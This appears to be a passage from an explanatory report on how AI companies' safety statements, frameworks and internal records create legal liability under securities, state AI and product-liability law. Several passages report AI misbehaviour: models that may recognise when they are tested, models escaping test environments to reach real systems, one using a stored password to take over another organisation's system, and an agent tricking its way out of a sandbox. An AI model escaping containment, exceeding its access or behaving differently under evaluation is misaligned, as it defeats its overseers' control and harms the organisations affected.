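Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts contained only puffery, such as general claims about its commitment to security. He also found its risk disclosures adequate, even though the company had not updated them after two earlier incidents involving customers. But he allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue, because its descriptions of passwords and access controls were specific enough that they could be proved false. He rejected the argument that the statement was only for customers, because investors could read it too.

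The ruling is a close parallel to the three pledges. Engelmayer considered one company and one set of damaging internal records, and he dismissed the claims over vague statements but let those over specific statements proceed. He was deciding only a motion to dismiss, so the ruling does not establish that the Security Statement was false, and SolarWinds maintained that it was accurate. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case without receiving any payment, saying that its decision did not necessarily reflect its views on other cases. Investors had already settled a separate lawsuit for $26 million.

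The FTC may be preparing a similar comparison for AI companies. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency could use these to compare what each company told consumers with what its engineers knew.

### Anthropic's S-1

A company files a registration statement on Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the amendment's main changes were financial, filling in third-quarter results and contractual commitments that Anthropic had left blank. Law360 Pulse's *What Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals About Legal Tech Ties* covered a further update. The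 statement took effect on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 per share. Section 11 applies to the text in force that day.

The safety passages that have drawn the most attention are warnings, not promises. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic describes its release decisions as judgement calls and does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise which capabilities to restrict. An investor would struggle to find a firm threshold in that description.

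Anthropic is equally cautious about its evaluations, the tests it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous. In the September draft, it said that models might know when they were being tested and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*. In the October filing, Anthropic says that it may discover some capabilities only after deploying a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It adds that, as AI contributes to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

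Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies on 12 November have already quoted this warning against Anthropic. The warning still protects the company against investors, who would struggle to claim after a disaster that Anthropic had led them to expect full insurance cover.

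Anthropic also leaves itself room to change course. It tells investors on the cover pages of its IPO filing that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It has therefore not promised to maximise profit or to put safety first in every case. In the filing, Anthropic says it delayed the main training of its next model by more than a month to improve security, and warns that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too.

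Anthropic has changed its safety framework repeatedly. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors and lists revisions going back to September 2023. Because the changes are public, an investor who bought shares in November would struggle to argue that the original pledge to halt still applied.

On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while retreating from its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Even if that criticism is fair, an investor suing under section 11 could not rely on Anthropic's reputation alone. The investor would have to identify a particular passage in the registration document and explain what made it misleading.

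#### Whether the filing is candid or softened

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing is. The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) calls it "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably, mentions existential risk only briefly and without saying who would cause it, and tries to sound like a normal company.

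Page counts do not settle the disagreement. Risk factors filled 80 of the 261 pages in the September draft, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and 93 of 335 in the public filing. The section grew, but its share of the document fell from about 31% to 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

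The wording gives both sides some support. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have given. But it makes that risk depend on whether people develop and operate advanced AI with enough safeguards, and says much less about what it would give up to provide them. Securities law encourages this combination, because a dire warning makes it harder for investors to claim that a company misled them, while a firm commitment gives them something to sue over. The filing's wording is therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are.

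#### Where the filing is most exposed

In its summary of risk factors, Anthropic says its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Alone, that sentence would have the same problem as Facebook's warning. But Anthropic also discloses in the filing that four of its models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, and that one had used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system. Courts read such documents as a whole, so these disclosures are probably Anthropic's best protection against a claim based on the word "may".

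Anthropic's more precise findings about the escapes are riskier. According to Almazora, Anthropic attributed the escapes to an error that left the test environment connected to the internet, and said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. Even if Anthropic looked and found no such evidence, the second claim could mislead investors if the search was superficial or if some of the company's own investigators disagreed. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can breach section 11 if it omits facts about its basis that would change how a reasonable investor understood it.

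Anthropic has already had trouble with a statement of this kind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and had later retreated from that explanation. The letter was not part of the registration statement, but an investor's lawyer would compare the two accounts closely.

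Even a successful section 11 claim might be worth little at first, because the offering price of $83 limits damages. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $82.79 on 25 November, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. An investor who bought and sold at those prices lost $14.38 per share but could recover at most 21 cents, the difference between the offering price and the sale price. Across all 980 million shares in the offering, that would total about $206 million. Anthropic could reduce this further by proving that something other than the misleading statement caused the fall. By 30 November the closing price had risen to $106.45, so an investor who still held the shares would have had no damages to claim.

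Statements that Anthropic makes after listing fall mainly under Rule 10b-5, which has no such limit. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until January to meet safety goals, and that its shares rose 15.9%. It also reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before newly trained models help build their successors. This pledge resembles the third version in the earlier example, because a log could show that a model had started such work on day ten. If Anthropic knowingly broke the pledge while still publishing it, and its shares fell when this became public, investors who had bought between the breach and the disclosure could sue for their losses, but they would have to separate the effect of the broken pledge from everything else that moved the price.

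### Whether a precise statement can be safe

The usual reply to lawyers who prefer vague language is that companies are liable for false or misleading statements, not for detailed ones. The SEC's complaint against SolarWinds alleged that the company had described its password practices inaccurately, not that it was wrong to mention them. A company can therefore keep the detail as long as it makes the statement accurate.

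The company in the virus example might have written: "Our current policy is not to release a model that scores above 20% on our virus test unless our chief executive approves an exception in writing. We have approved one exception. We may change this policy, and will publish any change before it takes effect." This statement is more informative than the original pledge and much harder to challenge if the company follows it. The company could release the model that scored 26% without breaking its word if the chief executive approved the release and the company updated its count of exceptions.

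Securities law supports this approach for companies that are already listed. Investors generally cannot sue over a plan or forecast if the company identified it as one and included meaningful warnings about what might prevent it. Courts usually want those warnings to be specific to the company, so describing the actual obstacles offers more protection than using standard phrases. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbor, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its S-1.

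The reply is correct about who should win such a case, but someone has to compare each public claim with the test results and incident reports, and correct it when the facts change. An honest error is no defence for the company under section 11 or consumer law, and a long statement leaves more room for error. Qualifications also make a policy less useful to readers. If the chief executive can approve any exception, the policy describes how the company decides but gives little assurance that it will refuse to release a dangerous model.

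A vague statement also has a procedural advantage over a precise one, even when the precise one is true. A judge can dismiss a claim over "we take safety seriously" as puffery within months, before the company has handed over any documents. A claim that a company broke a specific threshold is more likely to survive, and the company may have to go through discovery to prove that it kept its word. SolarWinds spent two years defending its Security Statement before the SEC dropped the case.

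## Laws that require disclosure, and whether silence is safer

Laws in three US states and the EU require, or will soon require, the largest AI developers to publish something about safety, and US courts penalise some kinds of silence by any company. A company might prefer to publish nothing so that it doesn't spend two years defending a security statement, as SolarWinds did, but silence can therefore carry legal risk too. The same laws do much less to stop a developer from being vague, so it may need to decide how precise to be separately from whether to disclose.

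### What the largest developers must disclose

California's law came into force first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

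A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. SB 53 applies that term only to a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

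New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

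Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws. The table adds the EU rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
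| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as California | Same as California | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
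| Private right to sue | For employees, over whistleblower protections; otherwise not mentioned | Expressly none | Expressly none | None |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $1 million (0.01% of sales) in California and $300 million (3%) in the EU.

### Which failures count as incidents

SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model, or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

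Most of the agent incidents of 2026 probably fall outside the state laws' reporting requirements. Nobody has reported a physical injury from the Hugging Face break-in or the Medicare breach, and neither came close to $1 billion in damage. The deception category might cover an agent that tricked its way out of a sandbox, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. The EU code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the state laws, a developer can still decide whether to report most failures of the kind OpenAI listed on its disclosure page.

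A short reporting deadline itself creates legal risk. Three days after an agent escapes, engineers may not know why, and a plaintiff can later contrast their first explanation with the final one. All three states let a developer file an amended report, which helps explain the difference but does not erase the first version.

### How industry objections changed SB 53

SB 53 was considerably stricter a few months before it became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing from July, describes the bill as it then stood. The committee's briefing for a September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns".

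| | Earlier in 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Detail required in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Reasons for releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Published | Not required |
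| Loss of control that must be reported | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53's good-faith exception protects a developer whose statement turns out to be wrong, if the developer honestly believed it and had reasonable grounds for it. For example, a developer that said its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon would not have broken SB 53 merely because someone later used the model to build one. Consumer law and section 11 of the Securities Act excuse honest mistakes less readily.

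The changes to what companies must publish removed some of the material that would have been most useful to plaintiffs. A company's explanation of why it released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have resembled Edward Ivey's memo at General Motors, but the company would have been required to post it online.

It is less clear that legislators were responding to a fear of injury lawsuits. The committee quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error." The groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries. The quoted passages do not mention suits by injured people. The briefing is therefore good evidence that concern about fines and leaks shaped SB 53, but only weak evidence that concern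 about tort liability did.

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without a common requirement, companies might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. That would be a reason for silence unrelated to litigation.

New York reduced its penalties too. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed amendments in March 2026, and the maximums are now $1 million and $3 million.

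### How plaintiffs could use the required records

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so a journalist cannot obtain them from the agency. A plaintiff can still request the developer's own copy in discovery, because the exemption does not make the documents privileged. All three statutes also preserve existing legal remedies.

SB 53 may also produce evidence of what a company's leaders knew. Large developers must let employees who manage catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must normally give officers and directors those reports and the company's responses every quarter. If an employee had reported a danger before a disaster, the directors would find it hard to claim that they had not been told, and what they knew is central to punitive damages.

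Illinois's auditors will have to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. The public will see a redacted report, but the developer must keep the full one for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A critical audit would help a plaintiff, while a favourable one would give the developer some of the outside support that helped Ford in the Texas seat-belt case.

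SB 53 makes it a legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks, and this provision could affect negligence cases more than any other. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright*, Justice Boehm refused to treat a company's manual as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for setting strict rules. But California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer that crossed its own threshold broke the law and should be presumed negligent. The argument is untested, and the developer could answer that SB 53 aims at transparency and leaves penalties to the attorney general. If courts accept the plaintiff's argument, publishing a strict threshold will be much riskier than it was when Boehm wrote.

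The New York and Illinois laws expressly provide that they create no private right to sue. Illinois legislators added that provision by amendment, according to the Daily Herald. California's SB 53 lets employees sue if a developer breaks its whistleblower protections, but only the attorney general can recover civil penalties. The statute neither creates nor rules out other private suits, so people who have lost money or property could argue that the state's Unfair Competition Law lets them enforce the disclosure duties.

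### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Courts in most EU countries have traditionally given injured people little access to a manufacturer's files, so silence was a better strategy in Europe than in the United States. The revised Product Liability Directive narrows that difference for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a hospital's AI appointment agent wrongly cancels a patient's scan, her illness gets worse, and she sues the developer. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses to comply, the product is presumed defective, and the developer would need the kind of evidence it withheld to rebut that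 presumption.

A developer that never ran the tests has no results to withhold, so this presumption might not apply. But the directive has another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A manufacturer's own ignorance of a defect is not a defence either. It can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

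The directive protects individuals who suffer death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not bring a claim under it, nor could a business whose commercial records an agent had deleted.

### The costs of silence in US law

#### Destroyed evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for an expected lawsuit and cannot replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it.

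Google let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours while it was defending an antitrust suit that the games company Epic had brought over Google's app store. Judge James Donato told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 they found for Epic. The jurors also saw plenty of other evidence, so the instruction may not have decided the case.

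Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, so neither company could easily claim that it didn't expect anyone to demand its safety records.

These rules do not punish a company for never writing a memo. If lawyers advise engineers to write less before any dispute arises, following that advice is therefore usually lawful, but deleting what the engineers have already written may not be.

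#### Failure to warn

A manufacturer can be liable for saying nothing about a foreseeable danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and lung cancer. The court held the asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, which meant they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products, and could not escape liability by choosing not to learn about the danger.

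A vague warning may not satisfy the duty to warn, because courts ask whether it conveyed the nature and seriousness of the danger. If an AI developer knows that its agent sometimes deletes customers' data after a failed command, telling customers that "AI can make mistakes" may not protect the developer. But developers owe this duty mainly to users and others whom the product endangers, and they can meet it without publishing a risk threshold or their internal estimates.

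#### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the best American example of a company punished for omitting information. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's public statements suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and its first reports to the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, did not mention the dragging. Cruise played a video of the crash for officials, but an outside review commissioned by the company found that internet problems had interrupted the video and that employees had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger posed by the cars and misrepresentation of safety information.

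| Who acted | When | What Cruise agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for the crash itself. They total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. Losing its permits was far more damaging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. If Cruise had given a full account on the first day, it might still have lost the permits, because the dragging was alarming, but there would have been no grounds for the three penalties.

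Investors also sued. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Michigan compared Cruise's public account with what it had been required to report to regulators. In March 2025 the judge let key claims proceed because the gaps were enough to allege that Cruise had knowingly misled investors. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect the new AI statutes to create many more chances for such comparisons. If a developer sends New York a frank incident report but posts a reassuring summary on its blog, plaintiffs could cite the differences to argue that the summary was misleading.

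### Why a vague framework is still safer

The same Michigan judge gave lawyers a reason to prefer imprecise language. Cruise's executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a technical term for cars that can drive without human help under specified conditions. Investors could sue over "Level 4" because an industry standard defined it, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would have taken to mean only that the car had no safety driver. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements.

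SB 53 strengthens that incentive for safety frameworks. The company that released a model scoring 26% on its virus test, above its 20% threshold, could now be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, even if it had deceived and injured nobody. If the framework had promised only to "evaluate biological capabilities and apply proportionate safeguards", the attorney general would struggle to identify a breach. According to the September briefing, SB 53 sets no particular standards for a framework's content.

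Other provisions limit how much a company can withhold. A developer that replaces a precise threshold with a vague one must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a misleading justification could break the law. It must still summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, so an empty one might not comply. The EU code goes further and requires signatories to define measurable risk levels based partly on what a model can do, but they must give the full framework only to the AI Office, not the public.

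The false-statement ban could also discourage companies from making voluntary statements. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argues that companies are safest if they never discuss catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts. The good-faith exception weakens that argument considerably, but a company might still have to prove that a chief executive's offhand remark was reasonable, a dispute it would avoid by staying silent.

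Complete silence is a poor legal strategy for a large developer because it breaks the disclosure laws and invites the kind of comparison that hurt Cruise. A framework that satisfies SB 53 but commits the company to very little reduces its exposure to action by the attorney general and to claims over false statements, but it reduces exposure to negligence claims less.

### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

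A constitutional case could let companies stay silent again. AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued to block it in December 2025. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and by discriminating against its viewpoint. It also argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and is too vague to be constitutional, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

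On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the summaries to judge a model's quality and reliability. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Much depends on which constitutional test the appeal judges choose. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling reason for a narrowly drawn law. Few laws survive that test. The trial judge applied an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one, arguing that the law only requires basic facts about a product. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) make the same argument in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, comparing the summaries to a list of ingredients. Rashkovich is a lawyer at LASST,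 which has filed a brief against xAI and is separately suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because the likelihood that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is partly a matter of opinion, while which datasets a company used is a matter of fact. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require online businesses to report on the risk that children would see harmful material, because this compelled them to give opinions on a controversial subject. California could reply that SB 53 is about weapons, crimes and loss of control, and does not require companies to judge what people should be allowed to read.

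A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts only in California and other western states and territories, so New York and Illinois could defend their laws in other federal appeals courts. Rashkovich told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California. Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also thought xAI was unlikely to win, but worried about the consequences if it did. xAI's loss on AB 2013 would not settle the matter for SB 53, because a developer could still argue that having to publish its view of catastrophic risk burdens speech more than having to list its data.

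## Whether companies respond by writing less or more vaguely

The disclosure laws let AI companies decide what engineers write in internal memos and, to a large extent, how firmly published policies commit the company. A company that fears litigation could write less, or write too vaguely to prove anything. Whether this helps the company depends on how much written records reduce accidents and how much they help plaintiffs.

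### When writing a risk down pays

If engineers act on what they read, a company that documents a danger makes an accident less likely. It may also become more likely to lose in court if the accident happens anyway. Its expected liability is:

chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs × size of the loss

A company that cares only about this figure gains from writing if writing lowers the product of the two chances. Suppose an accident with an AI model would cost outsiders $1 billion. The figures below are invented.

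| | Nothing written | Risk documented |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of liability if harm occurs | 30% | 70% |
| Expected liability, as a share of the loss | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Expected liability in dollars | $6 million | $7 million |
| Expected loss to outsiders, before compensation | $20 million | $10 million |

Documentation halves the danger but raises the company's expected liability by $1 million. If the company therefore writes nothing, the expected loss to outsiders is $10 million higher than it would be with documentation.

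Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. If documentation raised the chance of liability to 50% instead of 70%, expected liability would fall to $5 million. Documentation would also lower the company's total expected cost, from $10 million to $9 million, if the accident cost the company $200 million in repairs and lost customers whether or not anyone sued. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a written warning changes the odds of losing a lawsuit. Viscusi's experiment doesn't provide one, because the mock jurors decided only on punitive damages, in a case where courts had already awarded compensation.

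The economist Steven Shavell analysed a closely related problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In his model, a party can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how much care to take. Under strict liability, the party pays for any harm it causes regardless of what it knew, so it has good reason to find out. Under that rule, the chance of liability in the example would be close to 100% in both columns, and documentation would cut expected liability from about $20 million to $10 million.

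Shavell found that under negligence, a party can benefit from not learning about a risk if courts judge its care only by what it actually knew. It has much less reason to stay ignorant if courts also consider what it should have found out. American courts often do, as in *Borel*, a case against asbestos manufacturers, but punitive damages usually depend on actual knowledge. Shavell analyzed a party that chooses whether to learn about a risk, whereas a company's engineers may already know about one and simply not write it down. The company then keeps the knowledge while making it harder to prove.

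### What other companies told their staff

A 2008 General Motors training presentation listed 69 words and phrases that employees should keep out of their reports, including "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". The list became public in May 2014, when the federal car-safety regulator fined GM $35 million for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags.

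An engineer doesn't need those words. But the list also included "safety", "dangerous" and "defect", and the presentation suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". The word "defect" matters to anyone deciding whether to act, because federal law requires a carmaker to notify the regulator within five working days once it determines that a car has a safety defect.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. This is good evidence that employees wrote less for legal reasons, but weaker evidence that the lack of notes caused the delay. Valukas attributed much of the delay to engineers who classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue because they didn't understand that it also disabled the airbags.

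Google's practice was about competition law. Under a programme called "Communicate with Care", it trained employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and ask for legal advice, which could make the emails privileged. The Justice Department argued that the lawyers often gave no advice and were included only to hide the emails. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail, but he declined to impose sanctions. Although the training kept documents from the government, he ruled on the remaining evidence that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

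The allegations against Meta are the most relevant to the AI debate, because they concern research into harm. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's studies of children using virtual reality. They said Meta had changed its rules for sensitive research shortly after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. According to press accounts of the documents, Meta suggested that researchers could limit the risk by involving lawyers, so that their communications would be privileged, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Meta called the account misleading and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety since the start of 2022.

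A month later, a judge in Washington, DC, refused to let Meta withhold communications between its lawyers and researchers as privileged in a case brought by the city's attorney general. Judge Yvonne Williams refused because she found that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta said the communications were ordinary legal discussions and that it had not deleted any research. The judge did not rule on whether Meta had harmed anyone.

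These examples all come from companies in serious legal trouble, so they do not show how common the practice is. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, is a broader study based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who respond to data breaches. After a breach, a company often has outside lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators so that it can claim privilege over their findings.

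Interviewees said some lawyers told investigators not to recommend security improvements, or not to write a report at all. Lawyers also restricted which of the client's employees could see the findings, and refused to give insurers written findings. As a result, the staff who had to repair the network could have less information than the investigators had collected. The interviews connect legal advice to worse information inside the company, but they cannot establish how many breaches resulted.

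### The 6D effect

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same rules of evidence. If a written warning makes a company much more likely to lose in court, an employee can push the company to act by sending one. Casper calls this the "6D effect", short for "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers", and suggests that employees raise serious concerns by email instead of in conversation.

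In the earlier example, suppose a $5 million repair would cut the chance of the $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. With nothing in writing, the company has a 30% chance of being liable for an accident, so the repair saves it only $3 million in expected liability and is not worth buying. Then an engineer emails the chief executive about the danger, and the chance of liability rises to 70%. The company's expected liability is now $14 million without the repair and $7 million with it, so the repair is worth buying.

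The company would still have preferred never to receive the email, because its expected liability was $6 million before the engineer wrote it. The same incentive therefore produces both the fear of written records and Casper's effect. It gives the company a reason to discourage a warning before anyone writes it and a reason to fix the problem afterwards. An employee who writes a warning anyway can make the company safer, but a rule such as GM's is meant to stop employees from writing one.

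The evidence for the 6D effect is mostly anecdotal. Lawsuits centered on an ignored memo show that such memos are costly, but in those cases the warning failed to make the company act. Companies that received a warning and quietly fixed the problem seldom appear in court records. The effect may also lead a company to spend its money on whatever danger someone has put in an email, even if a different one is worse.

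### How firmly twelve AI companies commit themselves

Much of the available evidence on AI companies comes from the safety frameworks they publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Fully meeting every criterion would earn 100%. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

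The companies were much clearer about who decides whether to release a model than about what would make them stop. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on who decides, but all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing a pause in development.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and some of the new wording was looser.

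| Company | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it done | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Telling law enforcement about a threat | Immediately | xAI "may notify" it |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Models that speed up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
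| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | The written argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |

xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. In July 2025, a month before the final version, it had released a model, Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's limits.

The scores are limited evidence of legal caution. Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored "we may" lower than "we will", so the totals partly measure wording. They assessed only the published frameworks, so a company with strict internal rules but a loose public document would score badly. They also did not ask the companies why they chose their wording. They acknowledge that detailed commitments can increase liability, and regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

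### Anthropic's changing policy

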